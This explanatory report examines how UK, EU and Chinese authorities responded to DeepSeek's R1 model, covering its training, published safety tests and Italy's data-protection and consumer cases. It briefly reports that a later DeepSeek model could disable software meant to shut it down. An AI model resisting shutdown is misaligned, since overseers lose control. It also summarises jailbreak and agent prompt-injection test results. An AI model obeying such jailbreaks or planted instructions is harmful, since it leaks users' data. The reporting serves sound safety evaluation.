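# Government responses to DeepSeek R1 in the UK, the EU and China

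## What DeepSeek R1 was, and how it can test who owns a risk

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before answering. In mathematics and programming tests, it came close to o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek offered it free as a chatbot and a download. Within a week, the chatbot had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and American technology shares had fallen steeply. European privacy regulators then began questioning DeepSeek, and several governments banned the app from their officials' devices. In China, leaders and local governments promoted it.

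These reactions make R1 a usable test of who owns a given risk, which AI policy often leaves vague. A public body owns a risk when it has the duty to assess it, has the power to act on it, and is accountable if it misses the risk. Many bodies reacted to R1, but it is less clear that any of them owned the danger that AI researchers worry about most.

### The company and the model

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). The company, based in Hangzhou, held its first funding round only in 2026, raising around 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). The South China Morning Post reported that Liang was the largest backer. When R1 came out, before that round, DeepSeek had no outside shareholders whom a regulator or government could pressure. R1 is no longer among the best models,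 and DeepSeek has moved on to its V4 series.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves a great deal of computing. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to a Google translation system of 2020.

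*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers developed R1 from V3. They first made a trial version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program checked the final answers, and the training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

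R1-Zero's output was badly written, though, and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team first trained the model on a few thousand readable worked examples and then ran reinforcement learning. They next trained it on about 800,000 more samples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1. On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, R1 reached 2,029 points and o1 2,061. R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and was much further behind on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two models were not tested side by side.

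### What $5.6 million paid for

The training cost usually quoted for R1, about $5.6 million, is for V3. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The H800 is a chip that the American firm Nvidia modified to comply with US export rules. The figure covers V3's final training run, and DeepSeek expressly left out its earlier research and its trial runs on designs and data. The rental price is also not the cost of owning the 2,048 chips.

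Guo and colleagues later put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 chip hours. That brings the total for the two runs to a little under $5.9 million.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training cost to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. This gives some outside support to DeepSeek's figure for the final run, but it doesn't show how much the company spent on the work leading up to that run.

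The smaller number is probably more awkward for governments. V3's base model was already public, and a company that had such a base and knew what to do with it could produce a model in o1's class with roughly $300,000 of computing. This is a problem for any rule that sorts models by the size of their training run.

### The release and the market fall

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a detailed survey of the regulatory responses, attributes the $5.6 million to R1 and also gives 27 January 2025 as its release date. The correct date is 20 January, the date on DeepSeek's release notice (DeepSeek, 2025). The licence file on DeepSeek's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, went up the same day.

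The market fell on Monday 27 January. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value, which Berger (2025), in *Fortune*, described as a record one-day loss for a public company. A news report from that day, Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, already placed the launch in the week before and said that by Monday DeepSeek's assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store.

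Dating R1's release to 27 January instead of 20 January makes the official reactions look faster than they were. Christakis and Raj name Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, as the first to write to DeepSeek, on 28 January. By then the model and its technical paper had been available for eight days, and the app had become world news the day before.

### A service that governments can block, and weights that they cannot recall

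R1 reached people in two forms, both available from the first day.

One was the hosted service: the app, the website, and a paid programming interface through which other companies' software could send questions to R1. The interface cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. All of this runs on DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek receives whatever users type and can change or close the service at any time.

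The other form was the weights, the model's trained parameters. DeepSeek published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model. It did not publish the training data, so "open-weight" describes R1 better than "open-source". DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it trained on R1's output. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop, though it is much less capable than the full model.

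A company runs the hosted service, so a government that wants to stop it can order the company to stop serving the country's residents. It can also ask Apple and Google to drop the app, or tell internet providers to block the website. None of these measures is fully effective. When DeepSeek took its app out of the Italian stores, the Garante found that the website still worked.

Nothing comparable exists for the weights. Each copy runs without any connection to DeepSeek, and DeepSeek cannot switch it off. A government could still regulate firms that offer R1 on their own servers, as some well-known ones soon did. *DeepSeek*, an early analysis by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions Microsoft and the German company Aleph Alpha. Such rules would reach companies that operate openly but would do little about copies on private machines.

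The two forms also have different safeguards, which most of the public argument overlooked. In the hosted service, DeepSeek checks each user's question against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the conversation to V3 for review against eleven written standards, and can then withdraw the answer. A downloaded copy has no such filter unless the person who deploys it builds one. Guo and colleagues recommend that developers do so, and report that R1 is markedly safer with the filter than without it. A country that blocks the app therefore blocks the filtered version but leaves in circulation the downloadable one, which has no filter by default.

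### Four risks that officials ran together

In early 2025, people who talked about "the risks of DeepSeek" usually meant several risks at once. European officials told CSIS that they feared a race to the bottom on safety, and that the Chinese government might use R1 for surveillance or military purposes. Christakis and Raj put privacy in one group and nearly everything else in another, including access by Chinese intelligence, security flaws and answers that follow the Communist Party's line. It helps to separate four risks, because they harm different people and call for different remedies.

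Misuse of personal data harms the people who use the service. Someone who described an illness to the chatbot sent health information to China, where DeepSeek stored all user data under its privacy policy. CSIS noted that the policy did not mention the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Espionage through government devices harms the state. An official might paste a draft negotiating position into the app to have it shortened. The draft may contain no personal data, so a privacy regulator would have little reason to act, but a foreign intelligence service might want to read it. Christakis and Raj found that this fear was behind the bans on using the app on government devices in countries from Australia to the Czech Republic.

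Censored or biased answers harm the public's access to information. One of the eleven standards in DeepSeek's filter requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". For a service run from Hangzhou, that presumably includes Chinese censorship law. A student who asks about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 may get a refusal, or see an answer appear and then vanish.

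Frontier AI risk is the danger of severe, large-scale harm from the abilities of the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk on a smaller scale. They write that a user who tricks R1 into ignoring its safeguards can obtain plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They add that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections. Explosives are not a danger on the scale of frontier AI risk, but a pathogen would be, and a more capable model with the same weakness might help someone make one. Safety tests are needed to establish how close R1 itself came to that.

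The four risks differ between the two forms of R1, the hosted service and the weights. The first two come mostly from the hosted service, because a hospital or ministry that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send anything to China. Slanted answers can come from the hosted service's filter or from training, and those that come from training can also appear when people run the weights themselves. Frontier AI risk is greatest with the weights, because they have no filter and no company monitors their use for abuse.

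CSIS blurred this distinction when it suggested that a restriction under the GDPR would presumably apply to anyone who provided access to the model, including Microsoft. The problems CSIS listed were in DeepSeek's own terms and in where it stored data, and a copy on Microsoft's servers has neither problem. Christakis and Raj report that regulators also questioned the use of personal data to train AI models without a clear legal basis, and that objection could apply whoever hosts the model. But CSIS expected a ban on other grounds.

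### The test

An owner has to meet all three parts of the definition. A body that must study a risk but can't order anyone to act is an adviser. A body that has the power to act but no duty to study the risk may never use that power. And if nobody can hold a body to account, it is hard to tell whether it has a duty or only good intentions.

In the EU, data protection risks have a clear owner. In late January 2025, consumer organisations in Belgium and Portugal filed complaints about DeepSeek, and both knew which regulator to send them to. Under the GDPR, a person whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the regulator to court. It is less clear where the same organisations would have sent a complaint that R1 could help someone build a weapon.

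For each response to R1, then, there are five things to establish:

- Which body acted?
- On which of the four risks did it act?
- What legal power did it use, if it used one at all?
- What effect did it have?
- Who would have had to answer if nobody had done anything?

The fourth needs care because an action can succeed against the app and leave the risk unchanged. Banning the app from ministry phones may work well against espionage but not affect what strangers do with the weights. The fifth is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as a statute that names a responsible body or a court that can review a failure to act.

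The test's main limit is that a popular app draws responses to the app itself rather than to the model behind it. Officials took notice of R1 when millions of people installed a Chinese chatbot with a poor privacy policy, and Christakis and Raj date the regulators' concerns to the days after the app went viral. Privacy regulators and security agencies would probably have responded in much the same way to a Chinese photo editor. Their speed is good evidence that risks to personal data and government devices have owners, but it is little evidence of whether anyone owns frontier AI risk.

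A government's silence on frontier AI risk is harder to interpret. It could mean that no public body was responsible for the risk, or that a responsible body examined R1, judged it no great danger and saw no reason to say so. DeepSeek's own assessment is consistent with the second explanation, since it rated the safety of the model on its own as "moderate", comparable to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. A published evaluation, or a legal duty to carry one out, would be stronger evidence that somebody was obliged to check than any number of warnings about the app.

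## What safety tests of R1 found

At least six organisations published safety tests of R1, or of smaller models built from it, between January and September 2025. They found it easy to get harmful answers out of R1. Most did not measure whether those answers would help anyone do serious damage. METR, an American nonprofit that did test for dangerous abilities, found R1 roughly level with the best models of September 2024.

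### Weak safeguards and dangerous ability

If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, its safeguards have worked. If it answers, the answer may still be wrong, or no better than an encyclopedia entry. The model adds to frontier AI risk only if its help would get people past a step where they would otherwise have failed.

A refusal test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. The graders don't usually check whether the answers would work. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese open-weight model, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it scores answers to its biology questions for compliance and detail, not accuracy. An ability test measures how often a model succeeds at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into a practice computer system. For its ability tests, CAISI had the American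 companies' outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

An open-weight model's abilities matter more to its safety than its refusals do. CAISI notes that people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, so it treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. R1's poor refusal results mainly show how little effort a casual user needs to misuse it, and even good results would have given only limited reassurance.

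### Tests by companies that sell safeguards

Enkrypt AI (2025), an American company that sells AI security products, published its results on 31 January, eleven days after the release. In its tests, 45% of attempts to get harmful content from R1 succeeded, and R1 produced insecure or malicious code in 78% of cybersecurity tests. Enkrypt's headline was that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. It put the ratio at 3.5 for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

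Enkrypt's announcement gives only one example of such material, and it is weak. R1 explained in detail how mustard gas, a chemical weapon from the First World War, reacts with DNA. Enkrypt called this "a clear biosecurity threat", but the explanation doesn't help anyone make the gas. Pharmacology textbooks also explain what mustard gas does to DNA, because early chemotherapy drugs were close relatives of it.

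Cisco, the networking company, tested R1 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and Fortune (2025) dates their report to the same day. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and had a program search for jailbreaks, wordings that bypass a model's safeguards. It found one for every request, and the test cost less than $50.

Other models in Cisco's comparison did better than R1, though not all did much better. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives failure rates of 26% for o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism reports that Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also open-weight, failed 96% of the time, or two fewer failures than R1 on 50 requests. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety, but Llama 3.1 failed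 almost as often, even though it came from a company with an enormous budget and was not a reasoning model.

Both testers sell AI security products. Cisco noted that its method resembled the one in its AI Defense product, and it concluded that businesses need third-party safeguards. Enkrypt recommended "guardrails and continuous monitoring", which it sells. This commercial interest doesn't make their numbers wrong, and DeepSeek later published similar ones. But it probably helps explain why both companies measured how often R1 refused harmful requests, since customers can pay to fix a model that refuses too few.

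A third company, LatticeFlow AI in Zurich, published *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* on 4 February 2025. It tested two of DeepSeek's smaller "distilled" models, not R1 itself. One has 8 billion parameters and is based on Meta's Llama, and the other has 14 billion and is based on Alibaba's Qwen. COMPL-AI is a set of 27 benchmarks that LatticeFlow built with two research institutions, ETH Zurich and INSAIT, to turn the principles of the EU AI Act into technical checks. It is not an official test of compliance.

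The two models came last on COMPL-AI's leaderboard for cybersecurity. According to ITPro's *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?*, the smaller one scored 0.15 out of 1 for resisting hijacking and leaks of its instructions, against 0.84 for Claude 3 Opus. ITPro thought this might breach the AI Act, but the provision it quoted covers "high-risk AI systems", a category that depends on what a system is used for. Hijacking mostly threatens the business that deploys the model, so the result is weak evidence about frontier AI risk.

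LatticeFlow compared the distilled versions of R1 with the original Llama and Qwen models they were made from. The distilled versions were easier to hijack and more biased, but they produced less toxic language. Retraining had weakened some of the original models' protections, presumably unintentionally.

### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek itself published some of the worst results for R1. The version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 contains a long safety report. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 across the two languages. They then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers.

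| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek rated unfiltered R1 about as safe as GPT-4o. This holds for plain questions, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

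The American models' results include the effects of any filters their companies run, so they are not directly comparable with R1's. The comparison may still be the right one for a government, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer those models only with the filters, while anyone can download R1's weights.

V3 is a better comparison because it shares R1's base model and DeepSeek tested both without the filter. R1's rate under jailbreaks was more than twice V3's. Cisco may therefore have been partly right, because something in the training that turned the base model into R1 seems to have left it much easier to jailbreak. The low budget is a less convincing explanation, since V3 was cheap too.

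Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers to questions about illegal and criminal behaviour were unsafe, the highest rate of any model in DeepSeek's own comparison. DeepSeek's claim that R1 does exceptionally well on these questions therefore holds only with the filter.

At least part of DeepSeek's safety report dates from after R1's release, when it could no longer withdraw the weights. DeepSeek collected some of the comparison scores in April 2025, and the models compared include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not exist when R1 came out.

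### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and the later V3.1. CAISI compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

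R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

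CAISI's jailbreak finding looks solid. Its figure for the updated R1 was 94%, not far from the 86% that DeepSeek itself reported for the original. A reader could reasonably suspect a rival government's test of "adversary AI", and the evaluation did have a political purpose. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to study models from China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to declare that "American AI dominates".

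### What R1 could do

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), dated 5 March, had appeared almost seven months earlier. It covers tests of R1's abilities on 76 tasks, many of them in cyberattack, AI research and self-replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running). METR paid human experts to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. It then estimated how long a task could take a human before R1's chance of success fell to half.

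R1 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a human about 35 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for V3. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024, and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On six harder problems in AI research, R1 with 16 hours per problem did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile.

METR made its tasks easier than real cybercrime or self-replication, so failing them is a good sign that a model isn't dangerous, though passing them would not prove that it is. But METR spent less than a week adapting its agent software to R1, and saw clear gains on its practice tasks from doing so. It thought that basic further training for agent work, which anyone with the weights could try, might raise R1's abilities significantly. METR also did not check whether R1 was hiding its abilities, and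 its tasks did not focus on biology.

The hacking results that CAISI published in December 2025 support the same conclusion. R1 solved 16.7% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, R1 scored 26.7% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. GPT-5 was more than six months newer, so the gap doesn't show how R1 compared with other models in January. But R1's scores are low, and R1-0528, an updated version released before GPT-5, scored 35.5% on Cybench, about twice R1's score.

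R1's biology results are the least reassuring. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6%. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published the report in translation. A written test cannot show whether R1 would help a novice succeed in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies in practical skill. The score is still concerning because mistakes in this field could be catastrophic and R1 rarely resisted jailbreaks.

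### Was R1 dangerous enough for emergency action?

The case against emergency action rests mostly on METR's results. Weak safeguards do limited harm when a model can't help much with an attack, and R1 offered little that people could not already get from o1-preview. On METR's tasks, R1 barely improved on V3, whose weights DeepSeek had released in December 2024. No government treated that release as an emergency.

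Others thought the weak safeguards were a danger in themselves. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* makes a similar argument, but handles the evidence loosely. It reports research showing that DeepSeek was 11 times more likely than other models to be "exploited by cybercriminals". The figure apparently comes from Enkrypt, which compared DeepSeek's harmful output with o1's in a laboratory and did not measure criminal use.

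A better argument for alarm is that nobody could monitor R1's users or withdraw the model if it turned out to be worse than expected, as OpenAI could with o1-preview. If someone later found a way to draw stronger capabilities out of R1, every existing copy would become more dangerous. METR also published its reassuring results 44 days after the release, so a government that wanted to know in January whether R1 was safe to have in circulation could not have relied on them.

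The evidence suggests that R1 was too weak at cyberattacks and self-replication to be an emergency, but there is too little evidence on biology to settle much. Whatever the danger, no emergency measure could have recalled the weights. This is a reason to test models before release, or at least to give a public body the job of testing them immediately afterwards. In late January, the most useful step left was probably to press companies hosting R1 to add a filter. DeepSeek's figures suggest that a good filter would have cut the rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 86% to about 4% for those companies' users.

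Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI that the UK government (2025) had commissioned and published on 29 January. Presenting it in Paris in early February, he said that DeepSeek's arrival had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. His warning was about how rival developers would react, so it could be right even if R1 itself was harmless, and tests of the model cannot confirm or refute it.

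CAISI is the only government body among the organisations that published the tests described here, and none of them is a UK or Chinese public body. The closest European equivalent is INSAIT, LatticeFlow's partner, an institute of Sofia University and not a regulator. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) has a mandate to test advanced models and hosted the secretariat for Bengio's report, but that report was not a test of R1. Governments may have run unpublished tests.

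### R1 beside later models

R1 is weak by the standards of late 2026. CAISI scored it at 25% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. In CAISI's July 2026 results, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 90%, and stronger models have come out since. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 73%, V4 Pro 90% and Mythos Preview 93%. CAISI now lists Cybench and CVE-Bench as "historical" benchmarks.

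DeepSeek has stayed months behind the leading American companies. METR found that its mid-2025 models were similar to the leading models of late 2024, and CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. That lag is less reassuring than it was, because a model eight months behind the best of 2026 can do far more than R1 could.

DeepSeek's safeguards have improved less than its models' abilities. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reports that low-skilled attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every field tested, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

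Chinese testers have found problems too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers an October test by a Chinese AI-safety group. The group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) followed a month later. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings.

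## Italy: the order that blocked DeepSeek's chatbot

On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. No other European regulator had yet banned the service. The order appears to remain in force, but DeepSeek never fully obeyed it, and its website was still answering questions in Italian more than ten months later.

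### Two days from question to order

In late January, the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante about DeepSeek's terms and how the service worked, as the lawyer D'Ottavio recounts in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January the Garante wrote to Hangzhou DeepSeek and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek, the two companies that run the chatbot. According to its press release, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked which personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its AI, and how the company informed people whose data it had scraped from the web. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer.

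DeepSeek replied to the Garante within one day. According to the summary in the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Garante then checked and found that on 30 January the app had indeed gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek had posted a notice there warning of trouble with new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", but existing users could log in as usual. The Garante issued its order that day, 18 days before its own deadline. In its press release announcing the block, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the Garante called DeepSeek's reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

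DeepSeek's claim that it had not entered Italy is hard to reconcile with what it later told the country's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM. In a decision on the chatbot's false answers, AGCM (2025) recorded that DeepSeek's chat website had been available in Italy since 2 November 2023, and its app worldwide since 15 January 2025. Italians had been able to use the website for almost 15 months before the Garante asked about it. The number of users probably rose in January 2025.

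### Why the GDPR reaches a company with no European office

Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR extends the law to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services, paid or free, to people inside it. The rule depends on the user's location, so having its offices and servers in China did not exempt DeepSeek. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered a service to people in Italy and processed their data, because they could still open the website and log in to existing accounts.

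The conclusion is probably right, but the Garante did not first establish that DeepSeek meant to serve people in Italy. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company must intend to offer its services to people in Europe, and a website they can open is not enough to show this. DeepSeek could have argued that it had no such intention, since it had not advertised in Italy and published its terms only in English. The best answer to that argument is that DeepSeek could remove its app from the Italian stores within a day, which suggests that it had a choice about serving Italy.

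DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal, and there is no sign that it did. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), mentions an appeal against the regulator's decision on the American companion chatbot Replika but none by DeepSeek. The company began to behave as though the GDPR applied. By 14 February 2025 it had added a section for European users to its privacy policy, Christakis and Raj found, and in May it appointed a representative in the EU.

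### The breaches

The Garante found that DeepSeek had breached seven articles of the GDPR, as well as the chapter on individual rights.

| Provision | Duty | The Garante's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperate with the regulator | DeepSeek's reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Tell people what happens to their data | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
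| Article 6 | Have a legal basis for each use of data | The policy gave no precise basis for each use |
| Chapter III | Let people see, correct or erase their data | The missing information made these rights hard to use |
| Article 32 | Keep data secure | DeepSeek kept users' data in China |
| Article 27 | Appoint a representative in the EU | DeepSeek had none |

Most of these findings rest on facts that anyone could check, but two are weaker. The Garante inferred the Article 6 breach from gaps in the privacy policy, although a company can have a legal basis for using data without stating it. It found the Article 32 breach without pointing to a leak or technical flaw, treating storage in China as a breach of security in itself.

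Christakis and Raj still think Article 32 was a better choice than the GDPR's rules on international transfers, which some other regulators cited. Under EU guidelines, those rules do not cover a foreign company that collects data directly from its users.

The Garante based its order on the misuse of personal data. The order did not address espionage and made no finding about access by the Chinese state. A member of the Garante's board did say later, in an interview that D'Ottavio quotes, that China subordinates data protection to "state control".

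### What the order forbade and what DeepSeek did

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a regulator limit or ban a company's processing of data, either temporarily or definitively. The Garante called its limitation on DeepSeek "definitive", which in practice meant that it had no end date, but imposed it as an urgent measure while it investigated. D'Ottavio reads the order as a ban on collecting, using or storing Italian users' data until DeepSeek had fixed the problems.

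A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so the order effectively banned DeepSeek from serving people in Italy. It bound only the two DeepSeek companies, and the Garante gave no instructions to Apple, Google or internet providers. If DeepSeek disobeyed, it risked criminal penalties under Italian law and fines under the GDPR.

The Italian embassy in Beijing passed the order to China's foreign ministry, and warned the Garante that it could not guarantee the Chinese authorities would cooperate. DeepSeek evidently received the order. According to the Garante, the company complied in part by removing the app from the Italian stores, but maintained that blocking access from Italy was technically impossible.

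Neither point is convincing. DeepSeek had already removed the app when the Garante issued the order, so at most the order kept it out of the stores afterwards. As for the website, DeepSeek later promised the AGCM that it would show Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian IP addresses, which identify a device's connection and its rough location. If DeepSeek can recognise those visitors, it can also block most of them. Some would get round the block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location, but that doesn't make blocking technically impossible.

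On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials gathered evidence by asking the chatbot in Italian how it was and whether it could explain Pythagoras' theorem. The chatbot answered, although another Italian regulator had already told the service to stop processing data from Italy.

The Garante has reported neither a fine for this partial compliance nor an end to its investigation. Christakis and Raj found the ban still in force in January 2026. In July, the Garante's press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), listed the DeepSeek order first among its main actions of the previous year but gave no outcome. The order was still on the Garante's website in August 2026, with no notice that a court had annulled it.

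By then DeepSeek had dealt with some of the original complaints. Its privacy policy now gives a legal basis for each use of data, and it has an EU representative. It still stores the data in China, and Christakis and Raj found no clear way for Europeans to keep their messages out of its training data.

### The copies outside the order

The order covers the "DeepSeek service", meaning the app, website, software and related services that the two companies run. It does not apply to R1's weights, whether people run them on their own computers or other companies host them for customers. Those hosts must still comply with the GDPR.

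The Garante's 28 January question about training data could have extended to those copies too, but the Garante made no finding about training in the order and has announced none since.

### The ChatGPT block of 2023

The Garante had previously blocked ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault in the chatbot let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports of the fault, as it explained in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It soon imposed an "immediate temporary limitation", which the law firm Lewis Silkin called unprecedented in *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

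OpenAI had no EU establishment then either, and the Garante raised some similar objections, including that the company informed users poorly and had no valid legal basis for training. The Garante also objected to inaccurate answers and weak age checks. But OpenAI cooperated by improving its privacy notices and giving users a way to keep their data out of training, and the Garante lifted the block within weeks.

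OpenAI wanted European customers, but DeepSeek gave its chatbot away and said it had no plans for Italy, so losing Italian users was a weak threat. Christakis and Raj conclude that European regulators have limited leverage over a foreign company that does not prioritize access to their markets. That seems right for DeepSeek in early 2025, though the company later made changes.

OpenAI cooperated, but in November 2024 the Garante still fined the company €15 million for its early practices and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome upheld OpenAI's appeal in March 2026, and the Garante replaced its decision on its website with a notice, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

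PPC Land reports that the court annulled the decision on jurisdiction alone and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that establishment is located. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that for OpenAI this country had become Ireland.

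This ruling would not help DeepSeek now. The company told the AGCM that it had no offices outside China, and a representative in the EU does not count as an establishment. The Garante holds that when a company has no EU establishment, each national regulator can act on its own territory. But if DeepSeek opened an office in Dublin, it might be able to move its future dealings with European regulators there.

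### The consumer authority's case

The AGCM opened its own case on 2 April 2025 and made it public in June. It suspected DeepSeek of an unfair commercial practice because the company did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations", answers that contain wrong or invented information. The chatbot carried the warning "Generated by AI, for reference only", but in English even for people who wrote in Italian.

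DeepSeek treated the AGCM quite differently. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments, which it revised twice. It argued that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that its existing warnings were enough. On 16 December the AGCM accepted the commitments, made them binding and closed the case without finding an infringement. Reuters reported in *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) that the decision first appeared in the regulator's weekly bulletin on 5 January 2026.

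DeepSeek promised to show a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, another on the registration page, and a third inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to translate its terms of use, which the AGCM described as the site's first adaptation to any particular country. The company had 90 days to make these changes. The AGCM can fine DeepSeek between €10,000 and €10 million if it breaks its commitments, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

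DeepSeek's last commitment was to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current information from authoritative sources. The AGCM praised this as an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, but DeepSeek gave no target, so the AGCM would find it hard to show that the company had failed.

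The AGCM did not mention the Garante's order when it accepted the commitments. Under the commitments, DeepSeek must put a warning in Italian above the "Registrati" (register) button, but if a person in Italy presses that button, the order forbids DeepSeek to process the data they enter.

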